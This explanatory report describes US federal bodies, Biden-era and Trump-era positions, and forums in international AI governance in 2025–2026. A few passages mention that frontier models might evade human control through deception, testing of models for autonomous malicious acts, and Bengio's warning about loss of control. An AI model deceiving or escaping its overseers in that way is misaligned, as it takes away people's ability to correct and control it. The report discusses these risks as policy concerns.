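# US government positions on international AI governance, 2025–2026

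## The federal bodies and the forums in which they act

International AI governance covers the rules, agreements, technical standards and institutions that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. US policy changed abruptly when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The Biden administration had put much of its effort into international cooperation on AI safety. The Trump administration rejects "global governance of AI", meaning control of AI by international bodies (others use the phrase for any shared international rules or institutions). It has built its AI diplomacy around exports, coalitions of chosen partners and, since September 2026, talks with China.

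Most of the argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and translate. When connected to the right tools, it can also work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and it is then called an agent. Since 29 September 2026, US officials have written "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "AI". Researchers reserve that term for systems beyond human ability, which is not what the administration means by it.

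AI's risks cross borders partly because its users live in many countries. Michael Kratsios said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the leading American AI platforms have a billion users, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can copy and run it anywhere, and the developer cannot take it back. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* described the model as competitive with some of the world's leading systems. Federal testers study whether hostile actors could use advanced models to help develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. A pathogen developed this way could spread beyond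 the country where the model was trained.

Some people conclude from this that shared rules are necessary, if every country is exposed to every developer's mistakes. Others conclude that restraint at home would help rivals if they ignored the rules. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took the second view in September 2026, arguing against a pause in development because other countries are continuing theirs.

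### Who does what in Washington

No single department runs the policy. The table lists the officials in post according to the latest reports, dated between February and November 2026.

| Body | Powers | Official | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, with the National Security Council | Conducts foreign relations, directs the agencies | Donald Trump | Executive orders, agreements with other leaders |
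| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates and advises | Jay Clayton | A report on AI's risks and opportunities |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president | Michael Kratsios | Plans, speeches, delegations to summits |
| State Department, economic side | Negotiates with other governments | Jacob Helberg | Partnerships and supply-chain coalitions |
| State Department, arms control side | Negotiates, protests, organises joint pressure | Thomas DiNanno | Diplomacy on hostile uses of AI |
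| Commerce: International Trade Administration | Promotes exports | William Kimmitt | Trade missions, the American AI Exports Program |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Licenses, restricts and forbids exports | Jeffrey Kessler | Rules, licence decisions, blacklists of foreign firms |
| Commerce: National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Measures, tests, writes voluntary standards | Arvind Raman | Model evaluations, technical guidance |
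| Treasury | Imposes financial sanctions, screens investment, represents the US at the World Bank | Scott Bessent | Sanctions, investment rules, development finance |

The National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947, is where the president and his senior secretaries settle questions that cut across departments. It coordinates policy but cannot regulate companies. On 4 October 2026 Trump set up a second coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and the reported charter names three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice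 President JD Vance is a member, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that Bessent is too. The group has 120 days to report. Its reported subjects are mostly domestic (banks, power, transport, farming, the water supply), so its influence on foreign policy is still unclear. Clayton also took over the informal title of AI czar from David Sacks, an investor who stepped down earlier in 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

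OSTP cannot regulate anyone either. Congress set it up in 1976 to advise the president on science, and its influence depends on how much he listens to it. Under Kratsios it has become the administration's main voice on AI abroad, and it is gaining a role in testing models. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior officials of the government's testing centre would start to answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

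Two parts of the State Department handle AI. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy reported to the deputy secretary until April 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio moved it to the department's economic wing (Defense One, *Read the State Department's new org chart*, 2025). The move placed it under the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy and Environment (Weber, *Rubio downgrades cyber-AI office in major State Dept. reorganization*, 2025), a post Helberg now holds. Cybersecurity Dive called the move a demotion and reported that former officials were alarmed by it. The same reorganisation abolished the office of the secretary's science and technology adviser, according to FedScoop's *State Department reorganization impacts science, cyber bureaus*.

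The State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats, led by the career diplomat Anny Vu, reports to DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security. Computer Weekly describes it as having five offices. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the bureau leads the department's work on AI threats to national security, including "imposing costs on adversaries" who misuse AI systems. It shares responsibility for cybersecurity with the cyber bureau. The commercial and security sides of AI diplomacy therefore report to different under secretaries, and only officials above that rank oversee both.

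Commerce is also split between promoting exports and restricting them, and it has the strongest powers of any department covered here. Its International Trade Administration works in 80 foreign markets and implements the American AI Exports Program, a scheme to offer partner countries packages of US chips, models and applications. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for exports of chips, software or technical know-how, either by published rule or by letter to a single company. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions. NDTV attributed the block to national security concerns. The Financial Express described the measures as export restrictions and traced them to a dispute that also involved the Pentagon.

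NIST has no such powers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, tests models with the companies' consent. It has signed agreements with companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. NIST's official web page now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Commerce also made it the US representative in international discussions of AI governance, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. A slide that NIST (2026) showed its advisers in March described the aim of this role as shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI".

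CAISI is small for that job, and its leadership has been unstable. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* noted in November 2026. Collin Burns lasted only days as director in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting head, and he was still doing both jobs in November.

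Treasury was the last of the federal bodies to take up AI diplomacy, though it already administered the rules on American investment in Chinese AI and chips. In February 2026, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced that Treasury would also be responsible for a World Bank fund to help countries overcome barriers to AI adoption. According to MeriTalk, the administration was also considering sanctions that summer on Chinese firms it suspected of distillation, or training their own systems on the output of US models. Treasury or BIS would probably apply them.

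### How much force each official act has

Statutes carry the most authority, because only Congress can appropriate money, impose duties on private companies or empower an agency to impose them. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI. The statutes that matter internationally are narrower, and the most important is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. No statute makes CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, so the administration can rename the centre or move its staff more or less as it likes. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law that would make it permanent.

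An executive order is an instruction from the president to his officials. It binds them for as long as it stands, within the limits of statute, and a successor can cancel it, as Trump did on his first day back in office with Joe Biden's main order on AI. The September 2026 order on vocabulary shows these limits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in their communications and in "non-statutory documents", since a president cannot edit an act of Congress. An order can also set up a voluntary scheme for companies. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to build one for the government to examine frontier models before release.

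Agency rules bind companies, including foreign ones that handle American technology, provided the agency stays within its statute. Most agencies must publish a draft and take comments before issuing a rule. Congress exempted export controls from that procedure, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a rule into effect the day it is published and withdraw it almost as quickly. The Biden administration used this exemption in January 2025 to issue the "diffusion" framework, its worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was ending the framework.

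Nothing below this level binds anyone outside the government. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, lists intentions. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* summarizes the plan's international part as exporting American AI, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, strengthening export controls and coordinating on national security risks. Each of these requires further action. Trump signed an executive order on exports the same month, and Commerce then had to work out the terms. In February 2026, the International Trade Administration's *Under Secretary Kimmitt Leads ITA Delegation to Bangalore* (2026) still described the call for proposals from companies as "upcoming".

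Fact sheets and press releases are weaker still, and it helps to compare them. The White House release from the India summit lists programmes at the State Department and the Small Business Administration among the new financing for AI exports. In his speech there, Kratsios omitted those two and named the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation instead. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page on internal controls and audits, signed by six AI companies. It is voluntary, and the document itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks it.

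US acts towards other governments also vary in legal force. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A summit declaration is a political promise that no legislature ratifies and no court enforces. A vote in the UN General Assembly records a government's position, but the resolution is normally a recommendation. The United States has no veto there, so the Assembly can create a new UN body over American objections. The Security Council can bind member states, but the United States can veto its resolutions. DiNanno, who was not discussing AI governance, told the Senate that an arms control agreement offers only an illusion of security unless it is verifiable and enforceable. Hardly any existing AI declaration would meet that standard.

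### The forums

Multilateral forums are open in principle to all or most states. Coalitions admit an invited group. Bilateral talks involve two states, as with the talks on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in September 2026. The forums that matter most for US policy are these:

- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted since.
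- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The General Assembly created it in August 2025.
- The same resolution set up the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. Neither UN body can make binding rules.
- The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship.
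- The G20 adds the large emerging economies, China and India among them. The United States chairs it in 2026.
- The OECD, with 38 mostly wealthy members, keeps the AI Principles of 2019, which the first Trump administration endorsed. The Atlantic Council notes a recent American pullback from the organisation.
- APEC brings together 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the United States and China, and works by consensus and without binding commitments. China is the host for 2026.
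- The International Network joins national AI safety and testing institutes. The Biden administration convened its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and it has since changed its name.

### The delegation to New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 involved most of the bodies above. Kratsios led the US delegation for the White House. According to the White House, Helberg from State, Kimmitt from Commerce and Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India, accompanied him. New India Abroad had also listed Kessler, the head of BIS, when the administration announced the delegation. The later White House release does not list him, so it is unclear whether he travelled.

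Kratsios spoke for the president, rejecting global governance of AI and announcing a set of export programmes. Kimmitt spent 17 February in Bangalore, where he and his staff visited Google DeepMind and the Indian drug maker Biocon, among others. He also joined Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander for the Indo-Pacific, at a round table on defence technology. From there he went to New Delhi to promote the exports programme. India and the United States had just concluded a trade agreement that cut the American tariff on Indian goods from 25 to 18 percent, and Kimmitt presented AI exports as part of the same relationship.

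The White House did not spell out Helberg's task. His side of the State Department handles economic agreements between governments, such as Pax Silica, the department's coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains. The Atlantic Council also lists an AI Opportunity Partnership with India, on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure, among the administration's recent bilateral deals.

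Several agencies, including the Peace Corps, the Export-Import Bank, Treasury and NIST, had programmes in the announcement but no officials among the named delegates. Treasury's programme was its World Bank fund, while NIST is to help industry develop standards for AI agents. Commerce had chosen NIST's testing centre to represent the country in this kind of discussion.

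## The position the Biden administration left in January 2025

The Biden administration held that frontier AI created risks for every country, and that the United States should lead in building the tests, norms and institutions to manage them. Joe Biden made this official policy in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that leadership required developing safeguards and promoting them abroad, as well as making technological advances. He also wanted to agree on safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

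A year later Biden repeated the argument in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He recalled that the United States had helped set up the regimes against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and predicted that AI too would need "new global norms and coordination mechanisms". Vice President Kamala Harris, who led the administration's work on AI, spoke of risks ranging from catastrophes for all humanity to bias against individuals, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law.

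Biden's officials also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024) called keeping the American lead in the most advanced models vital for national security. In the memorandum, Biden warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors" and told the State Department to promote international norms that matched American domestic policy as closely as possible. He considered the two aims compatible because he thought a technological lead would help like-minded countries work together to prevent misuse and accidents.

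### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

The order's main duties for companies concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples in the order include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using these abilities.

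Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He used it to order the Commerce Department to make developers report any training under way or planned, who held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights from theft. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. However, the reporting section did not require companies to run such tests or give the government power to stop a release.

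Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

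In the order, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities.

Biden asked the State Department to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments similar to those American companies had already made. The Commerce Department was to plan how to promote technical standards abroad, and Homeland Security was to work with allies on protecting critical infrastructure. State and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) were to publish a guide to using AI in poorer countries.

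Biden ordered NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. The order did not create a new institute for this, but the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let AISI examine their new models before and after release.

### Agreements at the United Nations and in Europe

At the United Nations, the administration sought agreement from every government. Jake Sullivan said in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the United States had gone to the General Assembly for "a truly global conversation" and that the negotiations took nearly four months. The United States and 54 other countries, not including China, sponsored the draft published on 11 March 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*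 (2024). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote ten days later. China had joined the sponsors by then, and DW reported 123 co-sponsors besides the United States in *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

The Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing before AI systems go into use, and to give outsiders ways to report flaws and incidents afterwards. It wanted safeguards to be "internationally interoperable", so that countries could keep their own rules as long as these worked together. Much of the text concerns money, training and infrastructure for developing countries. The resolution covers only civilian AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* notes that it does not set rules, start work on a treaty or propose an international governing body.

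In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. China sponsored it and the United States supported it. For military AI, the administration used a separate, non-binding declaration on responsible use, which American officials had drafted on their own. Fifty-four countries had backed the declaration by October 2024.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law was the only binding treaty among these agreements. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Verma signed it in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe listed Britain, Israel and the European Union among the other first signatories. Matthew Miller (2024), the State Department's spokesman, described the convention as a "shared baseline" for governments' own use of AI, with minimum practices for managing risk and remedies for people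 whose rights a government violates. Signing did not bind the United States, which would still have had to ratify the convention.

### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the memorandum on AI and national security that he had promised in his 2023 order. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In it, Biden made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers and divided the testing of dangerous abilities among several agencies. He set deadlines in days, which the table converts to dates.

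| Body | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| State | Write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI | 21 February 2025 |
| National Security Agency | Be able to run classified tests of how far models could speed up cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy | Seek to be able to test models for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| Defense | Assess whether to develop and share AI with selected allies | 23 March 2025 |
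| Commerce, through AISI | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, and publish guidance for developers | 22 April 2025 |
| Director of National Intelligence | Identify weak points in the AI supply chain | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 22 May 2025 |
| Commerce, through AISI | Report to the president on what the tests had found | 21 July 2025 |

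All these dates fell after Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, so the Biden administration left most of the work to officials who did not share its aims. The State Department's strategy mattered most for diplomacy. It was meant to cover the UN, the G7 and relations with allies, include guidance on dealing with competitors, and build on agreements the administration already supported, such as the UN resolution and the G7's code of conduct.

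AISI was to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making biological and chemical weapons. It was also to test whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models able to do so. If it found a serious danger, it would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the developer would not have to follow the advice.

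### The network of safety institutes

By 2024 several allies had their own testing institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network to connect them, and Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. AISI chaired the network, whose members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement in Seoul and looked like possible members, but Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave the last place to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

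In NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), the two departments said they wanted to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The argument was partly commercial, since a company selling a model in ten countries would rather pass one set of tests than ten. In their mission statement, the network's members promised to work towards a common technical understanding of AI risks and towards practices compatible across borders. They would do research, develop testing methods, agree on how to interpret the results, and share information with countries at all stages of development. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and had no authority to make rules.

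Governments and private donors announced more than $11 million for research, mainly on synthetic content (images, sound, video and text that AI has generated or altered). The United States offered the most for a single year, $3.8 million through USAID, though this money was also for wider work on safe AI in poorer countries. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and a fund supported by AI developers and philanthropists together promised $4.25 million. The $11 million total includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money.

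Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers had led the network's first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when it should have relied on a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes could disagree about the same model only because they had set up the test differently. The exercise was a trial of methods and did not test dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons.

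At the same time, Commerce announced the TRAINS Taskforce, a US-only group that would test models for national security risks. AISI led it, and its members included experts from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency. The United States therefore kept the most sensitive testing separate from the network, which worked on shared methods.

### Talks with China

China was outside the network, so the administration dealt with it separately. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to address the risks of advanced AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. A White House statement of 13 May 2024 presented the first official talks on the subject, held in Geneva the next day, as a result of that meeting. Adrienne Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, said that Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council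 and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign and science ministries and the internet regulator, and Watson named no defence officials on either side.

The US and Chinese governments both called the meeting constructive, but the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressure", according to the Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Geopolitechs' *China's readout* concluded that the talks had produced very limited consensus and no agreement.

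When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons and leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand. The readout mentions no way for either country to check whether the other complies.

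### Objections at the time

Republicans attacked the 2023 order as a burden on American companies, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal it. Critics also argued that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed during the Korean War to secure industrial supplies, to oversee commercial software. But Biden justified the reports as a way to make sure that safe and reliable AI would be available for national defence, and he asked companies for information without requiring them to get permission for anything. His threshold was also high enough to spare all but the largest developers, and for those few the reporting duties were probably a modest burden. The legal weakness was more serious, because the next president could end those duties by cancelling the order.

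Others thought the measures too weak. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Viviana Munoz Tellez (2024) said that the UN resolution recognised some of AI's risks, "though not sufficiently". She was particularly worried about future systems that might be able to take control. Sullivan had called the resolution a baseline for further steps, and a stricter text probably could not have won the support of every government. The same criticism applies to domestic testing. Biden made AISI's tests "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer that wanted to hide a problem could have declined. But because the scheme was voluntary, the institute could start work without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

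Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China's absence from the network notable, given that China had attended the Bletchley summit a year earlier. The absence was also hard to reconcile with Biden's promise to seek common safety principles with competitors, because a shared standard for frontier models is less useful if it excludes one of the main countries developing them. The administration could answer that it was talking to Beijing in Geneva and at the UN, and that it had invited scientists from governments outside the network to San Francisco. Close cooperation on testing would also have been difficult while the US was restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it extended with the diffusion framework in January 2025.

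### What remained after 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), which removed the basis for its reporting requirements. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The administration also closed USAID that year, which had pledged the US funding for the network.

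Revoking the executive order did not cancel the National Security Memorandum, which was a separate document, but the memorandum's later status is less clear. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, marks the order as "now defunct" in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* lists the memorandum as enacted, without that label. These entries do not show whether officials still follow the memorandum's instructions.

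AISI and the network both continued, later under new names. The UN resolution also stands, since an American president cannot repeal a General Assembly decision. The revocation did not affect the signature on the European convention or the statement with Xi on nuclear weapons, though neither required the new administration to do anything more.

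## The Trump administration's case against global AI governance

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's main order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In the order, he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "engineered social agendas". He did not mention international bodies. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and his officials explained why they oppose global governance of AI in that plan and a handful of speeches.

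### How officials built the case

Vance made the first version of the argument at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He argued that restricting AI now would protect the companies already on top and paralyse a promising technology. He said that small firms faced endless legal costs under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that some had blocked European users to avoid them. He also warned governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

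But Vance also said that the United States did not want to act alone, and he asked for international regulation that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

The international section of the White House's July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan* describes an American lead in chips, data centres and models, and proposes to turn it into "an enduring global alliance" of countries that use American systems and standards. MeriTalk noted that the alliance was also meant to keep controlled technology away from adversaries. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that Commerce was to set up a programme for export packages. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action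 Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that the secretary of state would chair the group coordinating loans, guarantees and insurance for those exports.

State and Commerce were also given the joint task of using the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches to governance that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes a passage in which the White House supported cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that too many international efforts had called for burdensome regulation, promoted alien "cultural agendas" through vague codes of conduct, or come under the influence of Chinese companies.

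Kratsios presented the case to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". His list of "ideological fixations" included social equity, climate catastrophe and existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). The Stimson Center noticed a change of tone from earlier American statements.

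Kratsios gave a fuller version of the argument in New Delhi five months later. He said governance must serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and thought developing countries would lose out if governments concentrated on speculative risks. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades. He also repeated the rejection of global governance from his New York speech and, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), added that the administration had now said this many times.

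Helberg added an economic argument on 23 June 2026, in an essay attacking the idea of "digital sovereignty" in UN initiatives. As Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* summarises it, a country that tries to build its own computing infrastructure and frontier models will spend enormous sums reproducing what already exists elsewhere. Helberg instead proposes "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute new technologies while relying on trusted partners for the rest. Pax Silica, his supply-chain coalition, also divides work among partners, so one might supply minerals and another manufacturing.

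Officials have not made the whole argument in one place, but it would go roughly like this. Nobody yet knows which uses of AI will do the most good or harm, so countries will learn more by trying different rules than by agreeing on one set early. A mistake in a global agreement would affect every country and be harder to correct than a mistake in a national law, because many governments would have to consent to the change rather than one parliament. Governments would also have reason to try to take control of an international body with real power over AI, perhaps most of all those that want AI for surveillance. Countries can get most of the benefits of cooperation through trade.

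### Central control and the speed of adoption

Kratsios calls adoption the critical bottleneck, because AI cannot raise productivity until people use it. If companies had to satisfy an international regulator before releasing a model, people would get the benefits later. Vance's example of firms that blocked European users suggests that such delays can happen, though he did not say how often.

Vance criticised EU laws, which the EU can enforce through courts and fines. No world body has comparable powers over AI. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue cannot make binding rules, so they can hardly have slowed anything down. The administration's argument makes more sense as a warning about what such bodies might become.

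Kratsios's explanation of slow adoption also has little to do with international bodies. In New Delhi he said that adoption in the United States was limited by a lack of trust and regulatory certainty, and that developing countries also lacked money and technical skill. He said earning trust required policies to safeguard the public interest, which is an argument for having some rules.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that governments had managed dangerous technologies before, from nuclear arms to aviation. Aviation is an awkward example for the administration because common safety rules have made it easier for airlines to fly between countries. The Biden administration hoped common tests would do something similar for AI companies. But airliners stay in service for decades, while developers replace frontier models within months, so a detailed AI rule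 negotiated by nearly 200 governments might be out of date before it took effect.

### Capture by China, or by regulators

In the Action Plan, the White House objects to both burdensome regulation and Chinese influence in international bodies. Tech Policy Press suspects that it objects more to the regulation. The plan's list of bodies includes the OECD and the G7, and China belongs to neither, so the objection to those two must mostly be to what America's allies want.

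China openly wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI, as its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council. He promised 200 training programmes for developing countries and recalled China's proposal for a new global organisation for AI cooperation. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so such help could win support for Chinese proposals. That would still fall short of controlling the Assembly, which backed a US resolution on AI in 2024.

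Russia's delegate shared Washington's fear of capture, but saw the West as the threat. He said that Western states had too many seats on the Security Council and might use it to impose self-serving rules, and he asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible. Unlike Washington, he proposed letting the wider UN coordinate policy.

The risk of capture alone does not settle whether a government should leave a forum or compete in it. In the Action Plan, the White House chose to compete, at least on paper, and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the aim of countering China in these bodies. If critics are right that American absence helps China, staying away would make capture more likely.

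### Whether safety rules protect the biggest companies

Safety rules usually bring fixed costs, such as lawyers and audits, which a large company can spread over more customers than a start-up can. A leading developer might even lobby for strict rules to keep rivals out. Vance and Kratsios have a point, but the effect on competition depends heavily on who has to comply. The Biden administration's reporting requirements, for example, applied to almost no start-ups.

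The cost of computing is a more obvious barrier to entry than the cost of compliance. Kratsios said in New Delhi that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Compliance costs are probably tiny by comparison. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council that developers had relied on ever larger amounts of data and computing power. As a result, a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and they reached that position without an international safety regime to protect them from competition.

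Guterres argued at the New Delhi summit that a few countries or billionaires should not decide AI's future. Sierra Leone's foreign minister had made a similar argument to the Security Council, saying that AI development was so concentrated that the world needed a common framework to limit the harm a few countries and companies could do.

The administration answers that exports and open models spread the technology more widely, whereas an international bureaucracy would only concentrate power somewhere else. This is only part of an answer, because a country that buys an American system can use it but has no say in what the next model can do or when the developer will release it. A UN body would not give ordinary people much say either, since governments would run it and many of them are not democratic. Guterres's argument seems most convincing for decisions whose effects other countries cannot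 protect themselves from, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

The two sides also disagree about how dangerous AI is. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the American position partly to scepticism about existential, large-scale risks. At the same Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that scientists do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions, and that governments should plan for a loss of control even if the probability is small. Some extra protection for large companies may be justified if Bengio is right, but probably not if the danger is as speculative as Kratsios thinks.

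### Local law and national sovereignty

Countries have different laws on speech, privacy and much else, so a single set of AI rules would suit some of them badly. "Every country will want to chart their own AI destiny," Kratsios said in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. He told Tanvi Ratna in an interview for Fox News that American companies would build the infrastructure and the country deploying it would own it.

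A government cannot use national law to control how developers abroad train, test and release their models. It can punish misuse at home, but it would need the help of a foreign company's government to stop that company from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

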